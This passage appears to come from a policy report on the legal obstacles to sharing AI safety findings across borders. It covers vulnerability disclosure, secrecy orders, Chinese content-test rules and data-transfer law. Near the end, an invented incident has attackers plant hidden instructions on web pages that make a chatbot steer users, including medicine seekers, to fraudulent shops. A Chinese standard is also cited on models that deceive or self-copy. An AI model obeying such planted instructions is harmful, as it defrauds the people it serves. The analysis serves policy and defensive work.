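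American export law should not stop Alder from warning Linden at hour 1. In 2017, the countries that had agreed on the controls that deterred Hewlett-Packard added an exemption for sharing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, and the United States put it into effect in 2022. The exemption would normally cover warning Birch too. But if Birch were on the Entity List, Alder might need a licence to send it the unpublished details, just as an American evaluator might need one to explain a flaw to Zhipu.

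At hour 30, European law requires Birch to warn foreign authorities about a flaw that isn't yet public. Article 9 of the Chinese regulations appears to forbid this, because they are foreign organisations that did not make the product. Birch can argue that the article governs researchers who publish flaws, not manufacturers that report flaws in their own products. The argument is reasonable, but Birch would risk a penalty from the Chinese government by relying on it.

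Birch can reduce the problem by reporting to the industry ministry at hour 7 instead of hour 54 and asking for permission to warn the Europeans. It can also limit the early warning to the product's name and the countries where it is sold, and leave out technical details. If the ministry refuses or doesn't reply, Birch faces a true conflict until hour 60, when Linden publishes the fix. The flaw is then public, and Birch can send its fuller notification on time. Linden's warning at hour 25 limits the damage, although Birch's European customers may not know that their storage product contains Linden's program.

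By hour 54, three companies and authorities in both China and the EU know about a flaw that nobody can yet repair. Each new recipient could leak or use it. Alder should therefore give the technical details only to those working on a repair, and tell everyone else only about the harm. The first report under the EU Code doesn't have to contain a working attack.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

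On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on their websites (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No incident-reporting deadline clearly covered the discovery. The weaknesses are mathematical and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

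The companies had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government knew for days or months before everyone else.

The public learned of the findings in pieces. On 30 November Anthropic published a separate theoretical attack on some of the newer, quantum-resistant standards. Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to those standards faster, because AI companies had found problems in cryptography now in use. Many readers confused the two discoveries. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes mixed messages that left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, while the price of Bitcoin fell sharply.

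Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On 3 December he confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but referred to the NSA any questions about who had made it. Nothing in the companies' statement suggests that a law prevented them from telling Britain directly.

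Anthropic had been more open about earlier findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which threatened systems in use. Before publishing the November research, the company showed it to a group of outside cryptographers and the US government, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). The December weaknesses differed because they affected cryptography that people currently rely on.

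That difference justifies withholding the methods, and the Seoul exception for increased risk clearly covers them. Withholding the dates is harder to justify. They might reveal something about how difficult the discovery was, but they would also show how long the rest of the world had waited. The companies didn't explain why they withheld the dates.

Neither the companies nor the government has said whether the weaknesses break the affected standards or only undermine the assumptions behind them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that this silence led people to speculate, with some fearing that banks would be exposed within days. A statement on 2 December that named what was safe might have prevented much of this speculation without helping an attacker.

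### Whether the home government should hear first

Unlike a company, a government that receives an early warning can check the finding with its own specialists, protect military and emergency systems, and brief allies over secure channels. The case for warning governments early is particularly strong in cryptography, because no single manufacturer can repair a weakness in mathematics. Apache could fix Log4j for everyone, but replacing a cryptographic standard takes thousands of organisations years of work.

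The risk is that the same government also spies. The NSA protects American networks but also breaks foreign codes, so it gains from flaws that others don't know about. It reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and told Microsoft only after losing control of the tool that exploited it. In May 2017, others used that flaw in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. The worry about China's reporting rules therefore applies to the United States too, although American law doesn't generally require companies to report flaws to the government or forbid them from warning foreigners.

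The government may also start to direct the research. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites reports in the New York Times and the Financial Times that, before the public warning, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography. By 4 December neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that compared the agency's oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that tells only its home government lets that government strongly influence when anyone else finds out.

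Delay harms others even if no one attacks them immediately. The NSA itself warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. A foreign hospital or ministry that uses weak cryptography for another six months adds six months of records to what those adversaries may one day read. In this case the loss was probably modest, because governments had already advised organisations to move to the new standards. After the discovery, the NCSC called for urgent action but kept its existing advice and deadlines.

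Britain could count on a briefing because it has one of the closest intelligence partnerships with the United States. Most countries lack such a close partnership, but their citizens use the same cryptography. A company with customers in those countries can't assume that its home government will warn them.

For an ordinary software flaw, a company should tell the maker first, or at the same time as the government. Nothing in the Log4j case suggests that telling Apache later would have made the world safer. For a weakness that no single maker can repair, telling the home government first is reasonable if the head start has an end date. The company can propose that date in its first message to officials, along with a list of the foreign agencies it expects them to brief. If officials need longer, they can request an extension and explain why.

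### Antitrust limits on sharing between companies

AI companies can also warn one another, usually without breaking antitrust law. US law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar rule. But in 2014 the two US antitrust agencies stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 statute exempted such sharing from antitrust law, but Congress has recently renewed it only for short periods, so a company should check that it is still in force. The exemption was written for cyber threats and may not cover warnings about other dangers, such as biological misuse. Describing an attack, a flaw or a failed safeguard is usually safe. The risk rises if the companies also discuss prices, customers or launch dates, and it is greatest if they agree to delay their products together.

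## Publishing safety information under secrecy orders and content rules

A private warning about a flaw reaches a few chosen people, but a published safety report also reaches attackers and foreign intelligence services, so governments have more reason to interfere with publication. A secrecy order stops a company from publishing something true, while a content rule controls what a model may or must say and can also distort what the developer writes about the model. The Seoul exceptions will often cover omissions required by a secrecy order, but rarely those required by a content rule, because a politically embarrassing test result is neither dangerous nor a trade secret.

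### When a model's test results can become secret

Under Executive Order 14409, a developer that takes part in the government's classified hacking tests may learn things it can't publish, such as the test questions or its model's score. Results from the developer's own tests normally stay unclassified, but their status is less clear if the developer reruns an agency's test on its own computers, since the questions came from the government.

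*Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress, 2023), a federal appeals court opinion, explains that classification ends after ten years by default and that officials can extend it to 25. Even ten years is far longer than a frontier model stays in use. But the official may instead choose an earlier date or a particular event, so a developer can ask for the secrecy to end when, for example, operators have repaired the affected systems.

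Anyone who receives classified results must first sign a nondisclosure agreement. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court enforced a secrecy agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without the agency's approval, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. Before its staff sign an agreement, a developer should therefore check whether it requires government approval for later publications.

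Outsiders can't easily check the government's results either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that research centres already working for the Defense Department independently assess the standards. The centres could catch errors, but the public still wouldn't see the scores.

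The secrecy may also hide decisions about particular models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unnamed models, and that its reason for keeping this quiet is unclear. If the account is right, a safety report could describe a developer's own tests accurately and still omit that the government had objected to an earlier version.

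CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, used to publish some of its findings. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop releasing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government has also not published its voluntary testing framework. It refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

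None of this forbids a developer to publish its own tests, because an agency's decision not to publish binds only the agency.

### Twitter's fight to publish a number

In April 2014, Twitter sent the FBI a two-page draft report on the national security demands for user data it had received in the second half of 2013. Some were national security letters, which the FBI uses to obtain account records but not the contents of messages. Others were orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can also cover contents. Twitter asked which parts of the draft, if any, were classified, and waited more than five months for an answer.

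Twitter wanted to publish exact figures for the surveillance demands it received, including any zeros, or narrow ranges such as 1 to 99. The FBI refused, but said Twitter could tell users that only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of them were affected.

Twitter sued in October 2014. The next year, Congress gave companies four ways to report such demands, in ranges of 1,000, 500, 250 or 100. Companies can use the narrowest ranges only once a year and only for all demands combined. The lowest range in each option starts at zero, so a company using these options can't reveal that it received no letters of a particular type.

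The appeals court ruled for the government in 2023. Because the restriction depended on what Twitter wanted to say, the judges applied strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The FBI argued that exact figures, followed over time, would show adversaries which platforms it was watching, and that other companies would then publish their own figures and supply the missing information. As Bress acknowledges, the court's analysis depended mainly on classified statements. Twitter's lawyers never saw them, although one had passed the background check.

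The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference". The age of the figures supports this criticism. They were more than nine years old when the court ruled, yet the government persuaded the judges that publishing them would do serious damage. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

A government could make a similar argument about AI tests, since a series of exact scores might show an adversary which models can break which systems. But part of the court's reasoning helps developers, because the judges distinguished information that a company receives through a confidential government process from information that a speaker acquires independently. They discussed a 1990 decision that allowed a Florida grand jury witness to reveal his own testimony after the grand jury's term ended, but left in place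 a ban on revealing what other witnesses had said. By analogy, a developer has a strong free speech argument for publishing its own test results but a weak one for publishing the NSA's.

### The British order to Apple

Britain's Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which may require it to change its services so that the authorities can access data. Recipients are not allowed to reveal the notice, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. Apple received one in January 2025, and the Washington Post reported it on 7 February.

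The dispute centred on Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups with keys kept only on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the backups. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain that month. Users learned that their backups had become less secure, but they didn't learn why. Apple couldn't confirm that a notice was the reason, but as The Record noted, it could still say that it had "never built a backdoor or master key" to any product.

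Apple challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. The government wanted to keep the existence of the case secret. On 7 April 2025 the tribunal allowed the public to know who the parties were and what the case was about. It then prepared to hear arguments on "assumed facts", which lets judges decide whether an order would be lawful without confirming that it exists. Computer Weekly reported that a court document based on assumed facts described a demand covering all data stored on iCloud.

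That August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case that month, according to the civil liberties group Liberty (2026), and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew. The judges found that the government had authorised briefings to newspapers while officially refusing to comment. It had also let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice president. In the judgment, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) quote a letter in which two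 members of Congress say the government had forbidden Apple to discuss the issue further with Congress.

The notice's contents are still secret, and the tribunal will not consider whether it is lawful until 2027. For almost two years the government had said that even confirming the notice would damage national security. Yet on the day of the ruling, a government spokesperson told Martin (2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*) that it "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies.

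Apple's success is a limited precedent for AI companies. The secrecy failed largely because officials had already talked to the press, as a summary from the barristers' chambers 11KBW explains (Crane, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, 2026). A developer whose test results had not leaked would have a much harder case. Secrecy can also survive in other forums. In February 2026, Britain's information regulator still accepted the Home Office's refusal to confirm or deny that the notice existed in response to a freedom of information request (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

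### What a company can still disclose

In both cases the companies kept some ability to inform the public. The table suggests how an AI developer could use the same methods.

| Form of disclosure | Precedent | Use in a safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Range | US reports on surveillance demands | Give a broad risk level instead of a score |
| Description without figures | The FBI's offer to Twitter | Say that an agency tested hacking ability, without the result |
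| Visible gap | Twitter's redacted draft | Mark where a passage is missing |
| Delayed release | National security letters that Yahoo published in 2016 | Publish when the secrecy ends |
| Statement about the company's own conduct | Apple's denial that it had built a back door | Describe the safeguards the company uses |
| Briefing for chosen officials | Apple's briefings in Washington | Ask permission to inform UK AISI or the EU AI Office |

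If the secret belongs to the government, the company should get written approval for the wording, because even a range can reveal classified information. Twitter waited more than five months, which suggests sending the draft early.

Delayed release works best when someone has a duty to review whether secrecy is still needed. Yahoo could publish its letters because the 2015 law required the FBI to reconsider old gag orders. A developer can state in its safety report when it will review an omission, if it is allowed to mention the omission.

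Some orders forbid a company even to say that it has withheld information. The company can prepare for such orders by stating in its safety framework, before it receives one, that its reports may omit information the law requires it to withhold. This reveals nothing about a particular order, but it warns readers not to assume that the company found no problems just because a report mentions none.

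A riskier method is the "warrant canary", a regular statement that the company has received no secret order, which it stops publishing when one arrives. A court might treat the missing statement as a disclosure. The American reporting ranges start at zero, which prevents companies from using the reported numbers to reveal that a first order has arrived.

### What Chinese models must refuse

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company develops or uses only internally. According to *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026), providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion, endangers national security, damages the national image or undermines national unity and social stability.

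In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a document that turned these general bans into tests. It lists 31 risks in five groups: political and other prohibited content, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services such as medical advice. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

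Before launch, a company tests its model with three sets of questions:

- **General questions.** The company needs at least 2,000, covering all 31 risks. It tries at least 1,000 of them on the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
- **Questions the model should refuse.** The company needs at least 500 and tries at least 300. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent.
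- **Questions the model should answer.** These also number at least 500, with a sample of at least 300, and cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent.

The last set prevents a company from passing with a model that avoids politics altogether. The model has to discuss China's political system, and its answers to the general questions have to be acceptable to the authorities.

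The company can run the tests itself or hire an assessor. It submits the results when it registers the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials also question models directly. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they had done this with models from Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and 01.AI, a signatory to the Seoul commitments.

The 2024 document also tells developers to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malware, biological weapons or chemical weapons. These risks resemble those in the Seoul text, but the document sets no pass mark for them.

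### How content rules can distort a safety report

A Chinese developer could truthfully report that its model refused 95 per cent of harmful requests. If the requests came from the official test, many would be political, so the figure would be weak evidence of whether the model helps with a biological attack. A useful report would give a separate refusal rate for each category and state where the requests came from. However, publishing the political requests could break Chinese law, so outsiders might be unable to repeat the test.

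The rules can also affect what a developer counts as a failure. Suppose a tester asks about the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square, and the model answers accurately. The answer would pass a truthfulness test but fail a Chinese political test. The developer couldn't easily publish the truthfulness results for the version it sells in China, because they would show that the law had made the model less accurate.

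Filters can also mislead foreign testers. A hosted service may block a question because it contains a forbidden word, even if the underlying model would have answered it. The tester could then mistake a political filter for a safeguard against dangerous requests. Testing the published weights avoids filters on the developer's servers, but not refusals that the developer trained into the model.

These problems rarely create a real conflict with the Seoul commitments. A framework on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control needn't discuss Chinese politics. Chinese developers can publish safety evaluations, as DeepSeek did for its R1 model alongside a paper in *Nature* in September 2025. If a political rule does require an omission, the company can say which subjects its tests left out.

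### Beijing's reasons and the critics' case

The measures' stated purposes are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations. Many of the 31 risks, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, would be familiar to regulators elsewhere. Beijing also bases its case on sovereignty. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which Wang quotes, calls on countries to respect one another's sovereignty and strictly follow one another's laws.

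Wang replies that the rules protect the Communist Party's hold on power and that their effects extend beyond China. Tests have found that leading Chinese models refuse or evade questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping, or answer with official positions. The China Media Project, a research group, examined a local-language chatbot in Uganda built on an Alibaba model. The chatbot echoed Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government.

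The evidence for political bias is strong, but the cause of the bias is harder to establish. A model trained on censored Chinese text could repeat official views even if its developer never deliberately trained it to. The Ugandan developer's changes might also explain the model's softer treatment of the Ugandan government. Whatever the cause, the sovereignty argument is much weaker abroad, because Ugandan users are not subject to Chinese law.

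### Content demands in the United States and India

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models must not favour.

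The order is much narrower than the Chinese measures. It covers what the government buys, so a developer can decline the contract or offer agencies a separate version. A company that breaks the contract can lose it and have to pay the cost of removing the model. In China, a service offered to the public can't lawfully launch if it fails the political test, whoever its customers are.

The American order also lets developers meet the neutrality principle partly through disclosure, for example by sharing a model's standing instructions or evaluations, so outsiders could learn more about the model. But the government is a large customer, and "ideological" is a vague word. A developer that doesn't want to maintain two versions may change the model for everyone, or its safety report may omit a bias evaluation that officials might dislike.

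India briefly went further in March 2024. After Google's chatbot gave an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that angered the government, the technology ministry told platforms to get permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to Indian users. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later, after industry criticism.

### Yahoo and Google in China

In April 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo email account to send a website in New York notes on a government directive that told journalists how to handle the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen killings. Chinese investigators asked Yahoo for information about the account, and Yahoo supplied it. In 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison for giving state secrets to foreigners, and he served more than eight.

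Yahoo's general counsel, Michael Callahan, told Congress in 2006 that the company had known nothing about the nature of the investigation. The following year, a human rights group published the written request, which mentioned suspected state secrets. Callahan apologised for not correcting his testimony, and Yahoo settled a lawsuit brought by Shi, another prisoner and their families. Having the request in writing protected nobody because Yahoo handed over the information without finding out what was behind it.

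Google tried to limit the harm when it opened a censored Chinese search service in January 2006. It told users when it had removed results, though the notices didn't identify what was missing. It also kept its email and blogging services out of mainland China so that it would hold less data for the police to demand.

In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had attacked its systems and targeted the email accounts of human rights activists. It said it would no longer censor its search results, and in March it began sending mainland users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. China's own filters then blocked many searches, so Google's decision to stop censoring didn't give Chinese users free access to information.

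Google could leave China because it was a foreign market. A Chinese signatory such as Z.ai can't leave its home country so easily. Google's choice is therefore a better precedent for an American developer deciding whether to offer a model in China than for a Chinese company deciding what to publish at home.

### The Global Network Initiative

In October 2008 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) with human rights groups, investors and academics. Members promise to resist government demands that violate free expression or privacy, as far as the law allows. Four of its rules are useful for AI companies:

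1. **Ask for written orders.** The company asks which law applies and which official authorised the demand. As Shi's case shows, someone with authority must also read the answer.
2. **Read them narrowly.** If an order covers one test result, the company publishes the others. It also confines a country's content rules to that country where it can.
3. **Tell users.** The company explains what it has removed and why, unless the law forbids this.
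4. **Accept outside assessment.** Independent assessors examine the company's policies and how it handled particular cases.

The evidence that GNI changed its members' conduct is mixed. Its first full assessments, published in January 2014, found that all three founding companies complied with its principles. In 2020 its board reached a similarly favourable conclusion about all eleven companies in a later round. But this unanimous success is weak evidence, because companies choose their assessors from an approved list and company representatives sit on the board that judges the results.

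Outside evidence is somewhat more encouraging. Ranking Digital Rights, a research project that compares technology companies' public commitments, has generally scored GNI members higher on governance than non-members. But companies that already cared about human rights were probably more likely to join, and the project mainly measures what companies disclose.

GNI membership didn't stop some conduct that the rules were meant to discourage. Microsoft continued to offer a censored version of its search engine, Bing, in China. In June 2021 Bing briefly returned no images for "tank man", the protester who faced a column of tanks in 1989, even for users in the United States. Microsoft blamed human error. Google secretly developed a new censored search app for China, which the Intercept revealed in 2018. Google ended the project after protests by employees, politicians and human rights groups,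 so publicity probably did more to stop it than GNI's rules did.

Secrecy orders also weakened the outside assessments. American law prevented companies from showing assessors the national security demands they had received. EFF left GNI in October 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, because it no longer believed the companies could speak openly about their dealings with the government. The auditors that six AI companies promised to appoint under the White House accord could face the same obstacle. An auditor without a security clearance can't check whether a developer left out a test result because it was classified or used secrecy as an excuse. A cleared assessor, such as one of the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists recommends, could check this and publish a conclusion without revealing the result.

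## Moving evaluation and incident data out of a country

A security clearance lets an outside assessor read classified test results, but other laws protect the information about users in a developer's files. After an incident, investigators want the conversations in which the model misbehaved. Even a few of these can be very personal, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and families. To investigate misuse, they also need identifying details such as email addresses, payment details and IP addresses, which can show whether one group ran accounts in several countries.

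Evaluation data usually contains less personal information than incident data, since testers write their own prompts. But the results may describe weaknesses in a country's hospitals or power grid, and its government may not want those details to leave the country.

### Localization rules and transfer rules

A strict localization rule requires a company to keep every copy of its data in the country, while a milder one requires it to keep at least one copy there. A transfer rule lets a company send data abroad once it has met conditions such as signing a contract or getting approval. Companies often call both kinds of rule "data localization", but only a strict localization rule bars them from sending the data abroad altogether.

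China's rule on audit papers was close to the strict form. Most of the laws that affect AI developers in China and the EU are transfer rules. The main American rule restricts who may receive the data, so an American company can send a file to London that it could not sell to a buyer in Shanghai.

Keeping the file on a domestic server doesn't necessarily avoid these rules, because letting someone abroad log in and read it can also count as a transfer. In May 2025 the Irish data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could remotely access Europeans' data without adequate protection.

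### China's three routes and its "important data"

A company in China has three ways to send personal information abroad. It can pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, sign the regulator's standard contract with the recipient and file it, or get a certificate from an approved body. The certification rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity 2025 Year in Review* (2026).

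The choice depends mainly on how many people's information the company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year. The table uses the thresholds from Deloitte's *Cross-border data flow regulations*.

| Sent abroad since 1 January | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Information on fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive | No approval, contract or certificate |
| Information on 100,000 to 1 million people, none of it sensitive | Standard contract or certificate |
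| Sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certificate |
| Information on more than 1 million people, or sensitive information on 10,000 or more | Security assessment |
| Any "important data" | Security assessment |

Operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment for any personal information unless an exemption applies. Sensitive information includes health, finances, location and anything about a child under 14. A chatbot company may not know which conversations contain such information until someone reads them.

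An assessment can take 45 working days after the regulator accepts the application, far longer than incident-reporting deadlines allow. A successful result is valid for three years under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Facilitating and Regulating Cross-border Data Flow* (2024). A developer that regularly works with one foreign institute could therefore apply before it has an incident to investigate.

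Several exemptions are useful for safety work. Academic cooperation needs none of the three routes if it involves no personal information or important data, as Hunton's *New era of regulation for cross-border transfers in China* explains. A company may also send personal information abroad if necessary to protect someone's life in an emergency. Free trade zones can publish "negative lists" of restricted data, and companies there can send anything that isn't listed. Five places, including Beijing and Shanghai, had such lists by June 2025, according to Cory (2026), a trade policy consultant who testified before a US congressional commission.

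"Important data" is the hardest category to plan for. It broadly means data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked, whether or not it concerns individuals. Test results showing how a model could attack Chinese hospitals might qualify. According to Pillsbury's *China cross-border data controls*, data shouldn't trigger a mandatory assessment unless regulators have told the company that it is important or said so in a public notice. But Cory warns that the definition is vague enough for regulators to classify data as important after the fact. *Moving Data, Moving Target* (Sacks, Zeng and Webster, 2024) likewise found that the 2024 rules eased many transfers but left the regulator's authority over high-risk areas intact.

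A developer that is unsure whether it may send a file abroad should ask the regulator in writing first. In September 2025 the authorities penalised Dior for sending personal information to its French parent company without approval.

China's car industry has an exemption that would be valuable for AI. Under guidance from February 2026, described in DLA Piper's *China new guidance on data transfer and identification of important data* (2026), a car company can send personal data abroad without a standard contract or approval if the data is in a vulnerability report that the company has already given to the industry ministry. The exemption applies regardless of the amount or sensitivity of the data, unless it is "important data". This shows that Chinese regulators are willing to treat safety information differently, at least after the state has seen it.

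### The EU after Schrems II

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company needs a legal route to send even one European's conversation to a recipient outside the European Economic Area. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, as Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains. The Commission has made such a decision for the United Kingdom, so a company can send data to UK AISI without a special contract. The company still needs a lawful reason to share the data and an additional justification for health information, and it can send only the data the investigation requires.

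The legal basis for transfers to the United States has been less stable. The EU's highest court struck down the Safe Harbor arrangement in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020, both after complaints by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the court found that American surveillance practices did not meet European standards for privacy and redress.

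Since the 2020 judgment known as Schrems II, companies can still use standard contractual clauses, which are model terms that bind the recipient to protect the data. But the sender must check whether the recipient's government could override those terms, and add protection if necessary. Encryption is the usual addition when a foreign company only stores the data, but it doesn't work when an investigator abroad has to read the conversations.

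The current arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, lets American organisations that join it receive European data without such clauses. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that it had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026. The French politician Philippe Latombe lost a challenge to the framework in September 2025, and his appeal is pending.

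A newer objection concerns the Federal Trade Commission, which polices the companies' promises. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove its commissioners without cause. Schrems's organisation, noyb, argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that this ended the independent oversight EU law requires, and asked the European Commission to withdraw its decision. European data protection regulators asked for a review. In November a European Commission official said the situation was under "ongoing assessment" but that the ruling mainly concerned the framework's commercial side and did not affect standard clauses.

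noyb has identified a serious weakness, since the Commission's decision refers to the FTC 259 times. But the framework is still in force, and a company can't yet cite its possible collapse as a reason for refusing to send data.

The dispute also matters less to safety testers than to cloud companies, because only organisations under the jurisdiction of the FTC or the US Transportation Department can join the framework. That rule generally excludes government agencies and charities, so the US testing body CAISI and the nonprofit evaluator METR would probably need standard clauses or another route whatever the court decides.

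### The American rule on bulk personal data

The US Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) took effect on 8 April 2025. It restricts access to these data by China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, as well as by companies based in those countries and most people who live there.

The rule applies to sensitive data about more than a certain number of Americans, which the company counts over twelve months for each recipient:

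- 100 people for genetic data;
- 1,000 people for fingerprints, face scans and other biometric data, or 1,000 devices for precise locations;
- 10,000 people for health or financial data;
- 100,000 people for linked identifiers, such as a name together with an account username.

If a file mixes these categories, the lowest relevant number applies to the whole file. Removing names from health records doesn't exempt them, because the rule covers anonymised and encrypted data too.

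However, the rule applies only to certain dealings. It bans data brokerage (the sale or licensing of data and similar commercial transactions). It allows vendor, employment and investment agreements if the company follows security requirements that limit the other party's access to the data. In one of its examples, an American researcher exchanges bulk genetic data with a co-author in one of the six countries while they write a paper. This isn't brokerage because neither pays the other or provides anything else of value.

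By analogy, an American developer could share an incident file with a Chinese institute for an unpaid joint study. The analogy is weaker if the institute gives the developer a safety evaluation in return, because the department might consider the evaluation valuable. The developer can ask the department for an advisory opinion or a licence.

In another of the rule's examples, a company trains a chatbot on Americans' bulk health data and licenses it to users who include its Chinese parent company. If the company knows or should know that the chatbot can reproduce the data, the licence is prohibited brokerage. A developer should therefore check whether its model has memorised personal data before selling access to a Chinese tester, even if export law allows the access.

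### An incident file from three places

Rowan is an invented company that runs a chatbot through subsidiaries in Shanghai, Dublin and San Francisco. Attackers hide instructions on web pages that make the chatbot recommend fraudulent online shops. Some users were looking for medicine. Rowan wants to send UK AISI the affected conversations, one per user, with names, usernames and email addresses. It has sent no other personal data abroad this year.

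| Part of the file | Rule for sending it to UK AISI | How Rowan could reduce the burden |
|---|---|---|
| China: 140,000 users, 12,000 of whom discuss their health | Security assessment, because 12,000 exceeds the limit for sensitive data | Remove the health conversations and send fewer than 100,000 others |
| EU: 9,000 users, 600 of whom discuss their health | The GDPR applies from the first user, but the UK adequacy decision provides a route | Remove identities and any health details the institute doesn't need |
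| United States: 130,000 users, 15,000 of whom discuss their health | The bulk-data rule allows unpaid sharing with a British institute; the Stored Communications Act may not | Ask users' consent or replace the conversations with a summary |

If Rowan removes the 12,000 Chinese health conversations, the remaining 128,000 need only a standard contract or a certificate. But the contract requires the recipient to accept the Chinese regulator's supervision, which a British government body is unlikely to do. If Rowan sends only 90,000 of those conversations, it needs neither a contract nor a certificate. It must still tell the users about the transfer and, where it relies on their consent, get separate consent for it.

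The institute probably doesn't need all 90,000 conversations. A random sample of 5,000 would show how often the chatbot obeyed the hidden instructions, to within about 1.4 percentage points. It would also show which wording worked and whether the safeguards reacted. But a sample can miss rare events. If one conversation in 10,000 reveals a second, more dangerous attack, a sample of 5,000 has about a 61 per cent chance of missing it.

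The institute also loses the evidence about patients. Rowan can partly replace it with counts, such as how many people the chatbot sent to a fake pharmacy, but the institute can't use the counts to check whether the advice was medically dangerous.

The rules apply differently if the recipient is an institute in Shanghai. The Chinese conversations don't leave the country. The European ones need standard clauses and a convincing answer to the risk of Chinese government access, which TikTok failed to provide. The American part exceeds two limits because it contains health data on 15,000 people and identifiers for 130,000. If the institute pays for the file, Rowan is prohibited from sending it. Removing the health conversations would leave 115,000 users, still over the limit for identifiers, so Rowan would also have to delete the account details or include fewer users. If Rowan pays the institute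 for an evaluation, the security requirements apply and may prevent the testers from reading the conversations they are meant to study.

### What each remedy costs the investigation

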